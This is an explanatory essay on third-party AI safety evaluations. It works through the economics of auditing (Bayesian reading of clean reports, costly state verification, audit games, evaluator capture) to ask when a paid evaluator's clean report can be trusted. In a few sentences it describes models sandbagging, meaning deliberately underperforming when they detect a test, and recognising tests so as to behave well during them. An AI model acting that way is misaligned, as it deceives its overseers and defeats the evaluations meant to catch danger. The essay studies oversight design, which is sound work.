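# Paid AI safety evaluators and audit games: when a clean report can be trusted

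## Who tests AI models for safety, who pays, and what a clean report means

In a third-party AI safety evaluation, an organisation that did not build an AI model tests the model or reviews its developer's safety work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have outsiders check, often before a new model is released, whether it could help someone plan a biological attack, break into computer networks or deceive the people supervising it. These outsiders include nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, specialist groups such as Apollo Research and, more recently, the consulting firm Accenture. Outsiders do a minority of the evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation in 75 system cards (the documents that developers publish about their models) and classed 68% of the 519 evaluations as internal.

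Outsiders test AI models because a company has obvious reasons to go easy on its own product. But an evaluator that needs the company's fees or cooperation has some of the same reasons, and most of the people who rely on its report never see the evidence. So it matters how often a paid evaluator would issue a favourable report whether or not the model is safe, and what would change that.

The *developer* is the company that built the AI model. The *evaluator* is the outside body that tests the model and reports on it. The *overseer* is whoever relies on the report on the public's behalf, usually a regulator, though an insurer or a large customer can be in a similar position.

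### Who knows what, and who pays whom

The developer knows the most about a model because it has the training records, the internal test results and the staff who may have noticed something odd. The evaluator knows only what the developer lets it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than the public. Some evaluators now get far more access, and the overseer typically has only the report.

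Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two decent reasons for not giving the overseer direct access to all the evidence: some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering" in a post on the forum LessWrong, though he doesn't mean it as an insult. If a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out, the reader cannot check the reasoning and has to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's incentives affect how much the conclusion can be trusted.

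*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that the leading developers currently choose and pay for their own evaluations. This arrangement is usual but not universal. Brundage and colleagues describe a mixture of company payments and philanthropy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists a ban on result-dependent payment among its minimum conditions for credible work.

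A ban of that sort rules out the crudest bribe, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee regardless of its findings can still expect to get no more contracts if its report embarrasses the client.

Refusing the fee does not remove the dependence either. METR relies on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. More importantly, an evaluator of unreleased models cannot work unless somebody gives it access to one. Brundage and colleagues point out that this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings or disclosures that might lose them future access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that can use its own judgement and communicate its findings without undue influence, and that has the means to run and repeat its tests and to keep going over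 time. The paper treats philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls, and credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

All of this goes into one quantity, the *client value* B, which is whatever the evaluator loses by reporting a failure, such as renewed contracts, access or a side payment. B will vary a lot between evaluators. Buck says that for Redwood, being cut off by the developers "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat". It could well be one for a firm that only does evaluations.

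### Gathering facts, analysing evidence, certifying

People use "evaluation" and "audit" for several activities that call for different skills and can go wrong in different ways.

One purpose of outside testing is to gather new facts about a model. Before releasing GPT-5, for example, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions to test for skills such as hacking and laboratory planning. The groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tried the model both with and without its safeguards to see its underlying abilities.

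Another is analysing evidence that the developer produced. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it by further training. Few outsiders have the equipment and expertise for this experiment, so OpenAI ran it in house and asked outside assessors to criticise the methods and results. This process took several weeks and led to changes in the experiment. The research group Transluce is doing something similar in a six-week pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot as a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours like deception. Buck finds it odd that writers on AI auditing so often treat fact-gathering and evidence analysis as one task, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. The two tasks can go wrong in different ways,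 since a fact-gatherer may run a poor test, while even a careful reviewer may be misled if the most damaging evidence is missing.

Certification means checking a model or a company against a written standard. Kalkar and colleagues want governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI developers in this way. An IVO's finding would cover one version of a system in stated conditions of use, and would lapse when the developer changed the system. An Illinois statute moves in the same direction by requiring large developers to retain a third party every year for an independent audit of compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Not every evaluator wants this role. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

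Strictly, only certification yields a pass or a fail. A fact-gatherer may report just a score and leave others to argue about whether it is alarming. In the economic models of paid evaluators, however, an AI model either meets or breaches a fixed safety standard, and a *clean report* is a report that no breach was found. This assumption is more clear-cut than current practice, where Brundage and colleagues observe that developers' safety claims are often too vague for anyone to verify. But it makes it possible to calculate when a clean report can be trusted.

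### Four reasons for a clean report

Suppose, then, that an evaluator reports clean. There are four possible explanations:

1. The model is safe.
2. The model is unsafe, and a properly conducted test missed the danger.
3. The evaluator did not do the test properly.
4. The evaluator found a failure and withheld it.

An honest evaluator can easily miss a problem. A model may deliberately underperform when it detects a test, a behaviour known as sandbagging. The test may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

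A weak test can be hard to distinguish from an improper one because the developer often sets the conditions. Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints that developers demand results on extremely short deadlines. If a job needs three weeks and the developer allows three days, an evaluator that explains this in its report has done an honest but weak test. If it instead gives the same reassurance it would have given after three weeks, it has, for the overseer's purposes, skipped part of the test. In its current pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain such limits on its testing, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

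Withholding also varies in degree, from suppressing a result to softening the sentence that describes it. The developer may influence what is withheld, since contracts can give it the right to approve publications.

Skipping the test and hiding a failure are strategic choices by the evaluator, which may choose differently if fees, penalties or the chance of exposure change. A clean report can also come from a safe model or an honest miss, which the evaluator doesn't choose. Heavier fines may therefore persuade an evaluator to run the test it was hired to run, but they won't directly make the test better at catching a model that is sandbagging.

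### What the overseer can learn from a clean report

The *unsafe share*, π, is the probability before any testing that a model breaches the standard. The *detection rate*, d, is the probability that a full test of an unsafe model reveals the breach. Suppose π is 0.2, d is 0.6, and a test never flags a safe model as unsafe. These values are illustrative and aren't estimates for real models or tests.

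Suppose an honest evaluator runs the full test on each of 1,000 models, 200 of which are unsafe. The test exposes 120 of the unsafe models and misses the other 80. The 800 safe models all receive clean reports. In total, 880 models (88%) receive clean reports, and 80 of those 880 (9.1%) are unsafe.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

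probability that a model with a clean report is unsafe = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd) = 0.08 / 0.88 ≈ 0.091

So even when nobody cheats, a clean report cuts the risk by only a little more than half. That is useful, but one in eleven models with a clean report would still be unsafe.

An evaluator might instead issue a clean report every time, either because it never tests or because it hides whatever it finds. Of its 1,000 clean reports, 200 are on unsafe models. An overseer who reads one should still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 20%, the same as before reading it.

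| How the evaluator behaves | Reports clean | Share of models with clean reports that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always runs the full test and reports honestly | 88% | 9.1% |
| Does so half the time, otherwise reports clean regardless | 94% | 14.9% |
| Always reports clean | 100% | 20% |

The share of unsafe models more than doubles from the top row to the bottom row, but the rate of clean reports, which is the figure the overseer can see, changes by only 12 percentage points.

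It takes many reports to tell an honest evaluator from a rubber stamp that always reports clean. An honest evaluator will produce five clean reports in a row 53% of the time, and ten in a row 28% of the time. An overseer who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after five clean reports, put the chance of a rubber stamp at only about 65%. An honest evaluator's chance of producing only clean reports doesn't fall below 5% until the 24th report. A single reported failure would show that an evaluator doesn't *always* report clean, but the evaluator in the middle row would easily pass that test. To have an 80% chance of catching that evaluator, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest one, the overseer would need around 150 reports. By comparison, the 75 system cards in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* contain about 166 evaluations that were not internal, spread over many evaluators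 and many kinds of risk.

This also assumes that the overseer knows π and d. If developers had become more careful and only 5% of models were unsafe, an honest evaluator would report clean 97% of the time and look more suspicious than the half-hearted evaluator in the table. The detection rate is probably even harder to estimate.

### Reasoning from incentives

The overseer can conclude little from the track record, so they have to ask what an evaluator in a given position would have an incentive to do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, provides the terms for describing those incentives.

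A party's *best response* is the choice that leaves it best off, given what everyone else is doing. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to cut its safety work, and an inspector is deciding whether to pay for a test. If the inspector always tests and the penalty is large, the developer's best response is to do the work. But if the developer always does the work, tests find nothing, and the inspector's best response is to save the money. Once the inspector stops testing, the developer does better by cutting its safety work, and then testing is worth paying for again.

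An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In the inspection example, no pair of fixed choices has that property, so the equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, meaning that each party chooses at random with particular probabilities. The inspector tests just often enough that cutting corners and doing the work leave the developer equally well off, and the developer cuts corners just often enough that a test is barely worth its cost. With many developers, the probability of cutting corners can be the fraction of them who do so, and no individual developer has to choose at random.

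*Commitment* is the ability to announce a policy and carry it out even when doing so is no longer worthwhile. An inspector who can commit to testing half of all models may deter developers from breaking the rules, even though each test looks like a waste of money when the time comes to run it. Without commitment, developers will correctly expect the inspector to lose interest in testing. A statute or a protected budget can provide commitment when good intentions are not enough.

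The worked examples of evaluators and developers all use the same symbols and, unless stated otherwise, the same numbers. Money is in millions of dollars. All the numbers, including the values of π and d, are illustrative, not estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| π | Unsafe share: probability, before any test, that a model breaches the standard | 0.2 |
| d | Detection rate: probability that a full test of an unsafe model reveals the breach | 0.6 |
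| c | Testing cost: what a full test costs the evaluator | 0.5 |
| B | Client value: what the evaluator loses by reporting a failure | 2 |
| q | Discovery rate: probability that a false clean report later comes to light | 0.2 |
| L | Evaluator's loss: fines, licence, reputation and future fees forfeited if that happens | varies |
| G | Developer's gain from cutting safety work | 3 |
| P | Developer's loss if a test then exposes it | 10 |

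A *false clean report* is a clean report on an unsafe model, whether or not the evaluator knew the model was unsafe. If L were zero, an evaluator that cared only about money would skip the test and report clean, because a proper test costs it 0.5 and the only thing the test could find is a failure, which would cost another 2 to report. The table gives no fixed value for L because the usual question is how large L must be for honesty to be more profitable.

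## Costly state verification: audits promised in advance by an auditor that cannot lie

The oldest models of auditing leave out the evaluator's motives. In these models, which economists call *costly state verification*, one party knows the facts and the other can learn them only by paying for an audit. The audit always reveals the truth, so the only question is when it is worth paying for. The theory began with loans, where it is easiest to follow.

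### A loan whose outcome only the borrower sees

A company that borrows money usually promises to repay a fixed sum, however well its project does. The lender and borrower could instead agree on a payment that rises with the project's output. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, explained the fixed sum by supposing that only the borrower sees the output.

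In Townsend's model, the two parties sign a contract before the project runs. For every possible output, the contract states how much the borrower will pay and whether there will be an audit. The borrower then sees the output and decides whether to ask for an audit. An audit uses resources and always shows the lender the true output.

This rules out most contracts. Suppose a contract required a payment of 30 when output is 50 and 45 when output is 80, with no audit in either case. A borrower with 80 would behave as if it had 50 and save 15. So the borrower must pay the same amount, R, for every output that the lender doesn't audit. A borrower facing an audit must pay less than R in total, including the cost of the audit, because otherwise it would pay R to avoid the audit.

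It remains to decide which outputs to audit. If both parties care only about average amounts of money, the best contract with non-random audits is an ordinary debt contract, as Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, showed. The borrower pays R if it can. If it can't, it defaults, and the lender audits the project and takes whatever is there. Attar and Campioni, in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*, set out the argument in steps, two of which do most of the work:

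- Auditing a borrower that can afford R is a waste. The lender could skip the audit, collect R and save the cost.
- The lender should take everything in a default. Each extra dollar that it collects there allows a lower R, and a lower R means fewer defaults to audit.

(If the borrower dislikes risk, the lender still audits only low outputs but leaves the borrower something to live on.)

For example, suppose output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The loan is 40, an audit costs the lender 5, and the lender charges no interest, so it only needs to get 40 back on average. It collects R in full with probability 1 − R/100. Otherwise it audits, and it recovers R/2 on average, less the 5. So R must satisfy

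R(1 − R/100) + (R/100)(R/2 − 5) = 40

which gives R ≈ 63. The lender therefore audits 63% of projects, at an average cost of 3.15 per loan. Average output is 50, so the borrower keeps about 6.85. If the lender took a share of the output instead, it would have to audit every project, and it would need 90% of the output to cover its costs. The borrower would then keep only 5.

### Why random audits are cheaper

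Townsend was unhappy that the debt contract in this result requires an audit of every default, which is often more auditing than is needed to keep borrowers honest.

To see why, suppose the project yields either 20 or 100, with equal odds, and the other terms stay the same. A debt contract audits every claim of 20. The lender nets 15 from each failure, so it needs 65 from each success. A successful borrower that claimed to have only 20 would lose all 100 instead of paying 65, which is a much bigger threat than the lender needs to keep it honest.

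If the lender instead audits a claim of 20 with probability p, and still takes everything from a liar it catches, a successful borrower keeps 80(1 − p) on average by lying and 100 − R by reporting honestly. The promised repayment R is now 60 + 5p because the lender spends less on audits. The two amounts are equal when p = 8/15, or about 53%. At that rate borrowers still report honestly, but the lender audits about 27% of all projects instead of 50%, and the promised repayment falls from 65 to about 62.7.

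In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) worked out the general pattern of audits when a collector, such as a tax authority or brigands demanding tribute from a village, tries to extract money from someone who knows more about their own wealth than the collector does. In an efficient scheme, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the highest report never leads to one. In an example with three levels of wealth, the scheme that raises the most money audits the lowest report 60% of the time and the middle report 20% of the time.

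Honest people in these schemes never lose from an audit and often get a rebate. If the tax authority raises the tax on people it doesn't audit and gives the money back to those it audits and finds honest, an honest person pays the same on average. A liar pays the higher tax but never gets the rebate, so lying becomes less attractive and the authority can audit less. Mookherjee and Png reached a similar conclusion in 1989 for people who dislike risk. In Attar and Campioni's summary, as long as people keep something at every income level, the authority should never audit any report with certainty, and it should reward those whose reports prove true.

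Real loan contracts almost never include random audits. Boyd and Smith (1993), in *How Good Are Standard Debt Contracts?*, fitted the model to US data and found that random audits would save only about 0.003% to 0.03% of a firm's initial assets. Any trouble in writing or enforcing such a contract could easily cost more. The saving probably matters more in AI testing. A lender audits only defaults, whereas an overseer that did not randomize would have to test almost every model, since almost every developer says its model is safe.

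### Auditing the claim that a model is safe

The lender audits reports of low output because a borrower gains by understating its output. A developer gains by overstating safety, so the overseer should instead audit claims that a model meets the standard. If a developer admits that its model breaches the standard, nobody needs to pay for a test to confirm it.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies favourable claims of this sort, such as an applicant for welfare benefits claiming to have few assets. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, then applicants decide whether to lie. The audit rate it needs depends on the gain from lying divided by the penalty.

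The same reasoning works for a developer. Suppose that a developer which does its safety work gets a safe model, and one which cuts the work gets an unsafe model and claims that it is safe. (The unsafe share is therefore no longer fixed at 0.2, because it depends on what developers choose.) Cutting the work gains the developer G = 3. The overseer has an honest auditor test a fraction a of the models that developers claim are safe. A test exposes an unsafe model with probability d, which costs the developer P = 10. So the developer's expected profit from cutting the work is

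G − a·d·P

and the overseer removes the temptation by setting

a ≥ G / (dP)

With a perfect test, the required testing rate is 3/10, or 30%. With a detection rate of 0.6, it is 3/6, or 50%. A weaker test can therefore deter as well as a perfect one if the overseer uses it more often. But if the detection rate is below G/P = 30%, even testing every model won't deter a developer.

A bigger penalty reduces the number of tests:

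| Developer's loss if exposed (P) | Minimum audit rate, perfect test | Minimum audit rate, d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 30% | 50% |
| 30 | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes the two extremes as verifying everyone and threatening a huge penalty. Das and colleagues give real cases that fall between them. China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, so if the whole turnover counts as the gain, perfectly auditing 10% to 20% of exporters would be enough to deter violations. In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, checking about one driver in twenty would be enough to deter evasion.

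If penalties had no limit, the overseer could make audits as rare as it liked. Border and Sobel rule this out by assuming that nobody can pay more than they own. They note that the law also restricts punishment; for example, the US constitution doesn't allow the government to torture tax evaders. For AI developers, false alarms are a further problem. If a test sometimes flagged a safe model, a penalty large enough to make audits very rare would occasionally ruin a developer that had done nothing wrong.

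The overseer should audit somewhat more often than the minimum rate. At exactly 50%, a developer does equally well whether it does the safety work or cuts it, so all developers might cut it. To prevent this, Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, requires that lying be worse than honesty by a fixed margin, which also protects against small errors in estimating the gain. With a margin of 0.5, the audit rate at d = 0.6 rises from 50% to 58%. Jaag's formula also has G + P where this one has P, because a caught liar in Jaag's model loses the gain as well as paying the fine. If a caught developer here had to do the missing safety work, it would lose the gain too, and the minimum rate would fall to 3/(0.6 × 13), or 38%.

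Repeated audits also help, though perhaps less than they seem to. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 data controls each year and spots a deficient one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32% in one year and 69% over three. The three-year figure assumes that each year's audit is an independent chance to find the problem. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, running the same test three times may be no better than running it once.

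### When every report is clean

If the overseer commits to auditing enough models, every developer does its safety work and every audit comes back clean, which is the best result auditing can achieve.

A completely captured evaluator produces the same unbroken run of clean reports as an honest evaluator that deters perfectly. If the evaluator always reports clean, developers have no reason to do the safety work, so every model is unsafe and every report is still clean. If a fixed share of models were unsafe, the overseer could identify a rubber stamp from a long enough run of clean reports, because an honest evaluator would eventually report an unsafe model. Under perfect deterrence, an honest evaluator never finds one, so the overseer learns no more about the evaluator's honesty from a thousand clean reports than from one.

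The overseer needs other evidence, most obviously from a *back-check*, a second, independent test of a sample of the evaluator's work. In the captured case, every model is unsafe, so an honest second test with a detection rate of 0.6 comes back clean only 40% of the time, and the probability of five clean back-checks in a row is about 1%. With perfect deterrence, all five would be clean. The overseer would have to trust whoever runs the second test, but it wouldn't need many back-checks.

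### The temptation to stop auditing

Suppose 100 developers each claim that their model is safe, and the overseer tests half of the models at $0.5 million each. It spends $25 million on 50 tests and finds nothing. If the overseer is confident that the policy is working, it knew the tests would find nothing before it paid for them, so anyone looking for savings would look first at the tests.

The theory has this problem from the start, because an audit is useful only as a threat, and the threat has already had its effect by the time the audit is due. Border and Sobel point out that someone who can induce honest reports already knows what an audit will reveal, and would have to pay a rebate on top of the cost of the audit. Boyd and Smith say that the lender always prefers not to audit once the borrower has reported. Jaag makes the same point about a regulator that expects the truth.

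Developers can foresee this temptation, so the overseer needs a way to bind itself to its audit plan. Border and Sobel suggest that their brigands might swear an oath by a vindictive god, or set up a bureaucracy whose staff have no incentive to do what looks best after the fact. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee (1989) formalizes the second idea for income tax. A government that hands audit policy to a manager, and pays the manager according to simple public totals, can do as well as one that can commit fully. If the government keeps control and tries to commit itself to the same totals, it does worse.

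A law that requires regular audits, like the one in Illinois, only partly solves the problem, because ensuring that an audit takes place is easier than ensuring that the auditor tries hard.

Commitment also has a drawback, because the overseer can't use what it learns later. Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, study this trade-off in financial auditing, where the United States moved in 2002 from peer review among accounting firms to inspection by a public board. They model the board as an inspector that fixes its level of checking before the auditor decides how hard to work. A peer reviewer instead decides how much to check after getting a private hint about whether a clean opinion is wrong. Peer review works better than the board if the hint is good enough, but worse if the hint is worthless. Expensive checks favour the board, because a reviewer that hasn't committed becomes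 reluctant to pay for them even when it is suspicious.

Testing AI models is expensive, and it's hard to say how useful the hints an overseer receives would be. Tips from a developer's staff could be very informative, but an overseer that sees only the final report has almost no information to guide its audits. That seems like a reason to fix a minimum audit rate in advance and use any tips to add more tests.

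### What the calculation assumes

The 50% figure depends on several assumptions:

1. *The overseer can commit.* Developers have to believe that the audits will happen even after a long run of clean reports.

2. *The overseer can collect the penalty.* P is what the developer actually loses. If a court would reduce a loss of 10 to 4, even testing every model would not deter anyone at d = 0.6, since the expected loss would be 2.4 and the gain is 3.

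3. *The overseer knows the detection rate and the developer's gain.* An overseer that believed d was 0.6 when it was really 0.3 would audit half the models and deter nobody. The testing cost doesn't affect the 50%, but it decides how expensive the policy is.

4. *The developer knows whether its model is safe.* A borrower can count its output, but a developer that did all its safety work may still have an unsafe model without realising it. A penalty can't deter an honest mistake, although a test might find it. With mistakes of this kind, some audits would fail even under perfect deterrence, and the overseer would learn a little more from the record.

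5. *There is a fact to verify.* Output is a number, whereas "safe" may depend on who uses the model and for what. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, so the claim has to be specific in the first place. Their highest level of assurance, which they call treaty-grade, would justify confidence in an audit even if the developer took every opportunity to deceive the auditor. Townsend's audits meet that standard by assumption.

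6. *The auditor is honest.* Townsend mentions that a firm might have to hire independent auditors to prove its results, but a footnote adds that the model contains "no independent third parties such as auditors". An audit is something that the lender buys, like a measuring instrument, and it has no clients to keep. A real evaluator that finds a breach and stands to lose B = 2 by reporting it may prefer to report clean. If it always does, developers have nothing to fear from an audit, even if the overseer orders one for every model.

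## Audit games: choosing what to inspect and how hard to punish

A lender that audits a loan only has to check how much money the project made. An AI model can be dangerous in several ways, and an overseer that can run only one thorough test may have to choose between, for example, the model's knowledge of biology and its skill at hacking. The developer can then cut safety work in the areas it doesn't expect the overseer to test.

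An *audit game* is a contest between an inspector with limited resources and someone who may break the rules. In the narrow sense, the inspector also decides how severe the punishment will be.

### One inspection, many targets

The narrow version comes from *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013). Its main example is a hospital whose employees can open patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can't investigate every access. If it misses a violation, a journalist or government agency may expose it later, which hurts the hospital more than finding the violation in its own audit would.

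In the model there are n targets, and the hospital can inspect one. It announces the probability pᵢ that it will inspect each target i, and a fine x for anyone it catches. An employee then picks the most profitable target. An employee who violates target i expects

pᵢ × (payoff if inspected − x) + (1 − pᵢ) × (payoff if not inspected)

and the hospital expects

pᵢ × (payoff if it inspected i) + (1 − pᵢ) × (payoff if it did not) − ax

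The last term is the harm that heavy fines do to the hospital. It applies even if the hospital never fines anyone, because the threat of heavy fines makes for a fearful workplace. Heavy fines on AI developers could do similar harm if they made companies less willing to hand over evidence.

The hospital first commits to a policy that everyone knows, and only the draw is secret. Blocki and colleagues compare this to the computer security principle that a system should stay safe even when attackers know how it works.

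### Two risks and one test slot

Suppose a model poses two risks and the overseer can test for one of them. Cutting safety work on the first risk is worth 10 to the developer if the overseer doesn't test for it, and cutting it on the second is worth 6. The developer gets nothing if the overseer tests for the risk it neglected. (These gains replace the usual G = 3, and the test is perfect, so d = 1.)

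If the overseer always tests for the first risk, the developer neglects the second and gains 6. The overseer does better by testing for the first risk with probability 0.625 and the second with probability 0.375. The developer then expects 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 from neglecting the first risk and 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 from neglecting the second. Any other split would let the developer expect more than 3.75 from neglecting one of them.

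Adding a fine of 4 moves the probability that equalises the temptations to 0.583 and lowers the temptation to 1.83. The overseer can shift some testing towards the second risk because a flat fine is large compared with a gain of 6.

But 1.83 is above zero, so the developer still cheats. To remove the temptation, the fine has to reach the square root of 60, or about 7.75. With the usual detection rate of 0.6, the fine would have to be about 18.3.

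### Why a computer can't just search for the best fine

Suppose neglected safety work costs the public 20 if the overseer misses it and 5 if the overseer catches it, and each unit of the fine costs the overseer 1. With a perfect test, the results are:

| Fine | Chance of testing for the first risk | Does the developer cheat? | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | Yes | −10.6 |
| 4 | 58.3% | Yes | −15.3 |
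| 7.75 | 56.3% | No | −7.75 |
| 12 | Anything from 45% to 67% | No | −12 |

(When the developer is indifferent, the model assumes that it does what the overseer prefers. In practice the overseer would set the fine slightly above 7.75.)

A fine of 4 is worse than no fine, because the overseer loses by imposing it and the developer cheats anyway. Someone who tried only small fines would wrongly conclude that fines don't work. A search algorithm that moves towards better results can go wrong in the same way, which is why Blocki and colleagues reject a simple binary search. The best fine also depends heavily on how much the overseer loses per unit of fine. If that loss were 2 instead of 1, the overseer would do best with no fine.

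The problem is mathematically difficult because the violator's payoff depends on the inspection probability multiplied by the fine. If the fine is fixed, the rest of the problem is linear and standard software solves it quickly. If both can vary, the set of allowed policies is not convex, meaning that a policy halfway between two allowed ones may not be allowed.

In the example, the first risk is at least as tempting as the second when there is no fine and the testing rate is 62.5%, and also when the fine is 6 and the rate is 57.1%. But under the policy halfway between these two, a fine of 3 and a rate of 59.8%, the second risk is more tempting.

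The algorithm gets round this in four steps:

1. Assume that the violator will choose a particular target, and look for the inspector's best policy in that case. Repeat for every target and keep the best answer.
2. Divide the other targets into two groups. Under the best policy, each one is either exactly as tempting as the chosen target or never inspected. If it were less tempting and still got inspections, the inspector could use some of them elsewhere.
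3. Sort the targets by how tempting they are without inspection. The never-inspected ones come at the bottom of the list, so there are only about n places where the dividing line could be.
4. For each dividing line, write all the probabilities in terms of the fine. This leaves a problem with one unknown, which calculus turns into finding the roots of a polynomial.

The exact answer may be irrational, like the square root of 60, so the algorithm approximates it to whatever accuracy the user wants. Its running time grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of targets.

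*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several inspectors, each of whom can check only some targets. This fits AI testing, where a hacking specialist can't run a biology test. Suppose there are five biological risks, and the only laboratory that can test for them has time to test for only one. The average chance of testing for each risk is then at most 20%, however many hacking specialists the overseer employs.

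A problem with 200 targets and 100 inspectors took 81 minutes to solve on a desktop computer. An AI overseer's problem would be much smaller, so computing power isn't the obstacle. Blocki and colleagues also remark that nobody knows the inputs to such games with certainty, so extreme precision is pointless. For AI developers, the uncertain inputs would include the 10 and the 6.

### Many developers at once

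An overseer usually faces many developers, and the worst case is that they all cheat together. Das and colleagues plan for that case in their model of a welfare agency that decides how often to audit each kind of claim. If an audit policy allows more than one equilibrium, they assume that the applicants settle on the one that is worst for the agency.

They find that applicants who would get less than some threshold by being honest all lie, and everyone above it tells the truth. This is because a liar's expected payoff is the same whatever their true circumstances, while an honest claim is worth more to people who qualify for more. If a regulator gave safer models wider permissions, it should expect false claims mainly from developers whose models qualified for the narrowest permissions.

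In an example from Das and colleagues, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and a caught liar pays 4. If the agency audits fewer than a quarter of the larger claims, everyone who qualifies for the smaller payment claims the larger one. If it audits slightly more than a quarter, nobody lies, and the agency's payoff is close to 1.88 per applicant. At exactly a quarter, its worst-case payoff is 0.25.

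Das and colleagues also prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits never hurt the agency. As with developers, a bigger penalty lets the agency save money by auditing less often. This result holds only if the agency can commit to an audit rate and harsher punishment has no downside of its own. Without commitment, a larger penalty lowers the audit rate without improving compliance, the "paradox of penalties" that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes. In the hospital model, harsher punishment does have a downside, and a moderate fine can be worse than none.

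A tight budget is more dangerous than a high price per audit. Das and colleagues show that below a certain budget, an equilibrium exists in which everybody makes the most favourable claim. With the usual numbers for AI developers, they are deterred only if they face at least a 50% chance of being tested. If the overseer can afford 40 tests for 100 developers and spreads them evenly, each developer that cuts its safety work gains 3 and expects to lose 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4, so all 100 may cheat.

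An overseer that can tell the developers apart can do better by announcing that 80 of them face a 50% chance of a test and the other 20 face none. This deters about 80 developers instead of none (slightly fewer if deterring each one takes a rate a little above 50%). The sensible choice would be to exempt the 20 whose models could do the least harm, though exempting anyone openly might be hard to defend in public.

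### Risks that the tests don't cover

So far the overseer has had a complete list of risks. Even then, a developer will prioritise the risks that the overseer watches most closely. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study an auditor that sees only statistics about different harms, blurred with noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. The auditor decides which statistics to make clearer and follow up.

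Their example has three harms, and the first matters three times as much as each of the others. When the auditor moves most of its attention to the first harm, the developer roughly doubles its work on that harm and cuts its work on the other two by more than two thirds. Total harm, weighted by importance, falls by only about 5%.

The problem is harder when the evaluator has no test for a danger. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model an evaluator that knows only some of the capabilities that matter to society, and a developer that may know others. They prove that no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best outcome, because the developer has no reason to work on anything the tests don't cover.

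Truong and colleagues propose drawing the test at random and keeping the draw secret. Suppose the evaluator can test only for hacking, but the developer also knows about a risk of manipulation. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the hidden test is about manipulation, it has a reason to address that risk too, even though no such test exists. They show that the result is best for society when the developer's beliefs about the test match the real importance of each capability. The possible loss grows as the gap between beliefs and importance widens.

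This relies on the developer overestimating the evaluator, and the developer will learn. If the evaluator reveals k tasks per round out of N that matter, the upper limit on society's loss after t rounds is proportional to kt/(kt + N). With 400 tasks and ten revealed per round, the limit reaches a fifth of its maximum after ten rounds and half after forty. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the developer's learning but makes each score noisier.

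The evaluator can keep ahead by adding tests for gaps it discovers, for example from reports of accidents. In a simulation based on a standard set of exam questions, the loss peaked and then shrank when the evaluator did this, but kept growing if it never did. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update rarely. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do this by default, and note that Stanford's HELM project added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

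Keeping tests private doesn't always help, however. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, their customers, a regulator and investors. Private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper offers the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a forecast.

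### What the number of inspections reveals

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to judge an overseer by how many inspections it makes. It studies *machine unlearning*, which means removing the influence of someone's personal data from a trained model. In its audit game, a company chooses how thoroughly to do this, knowing that thorough removal makes the model worse. An auditor chooses how many tests to run and fines the company if any test finds a trace of the data.

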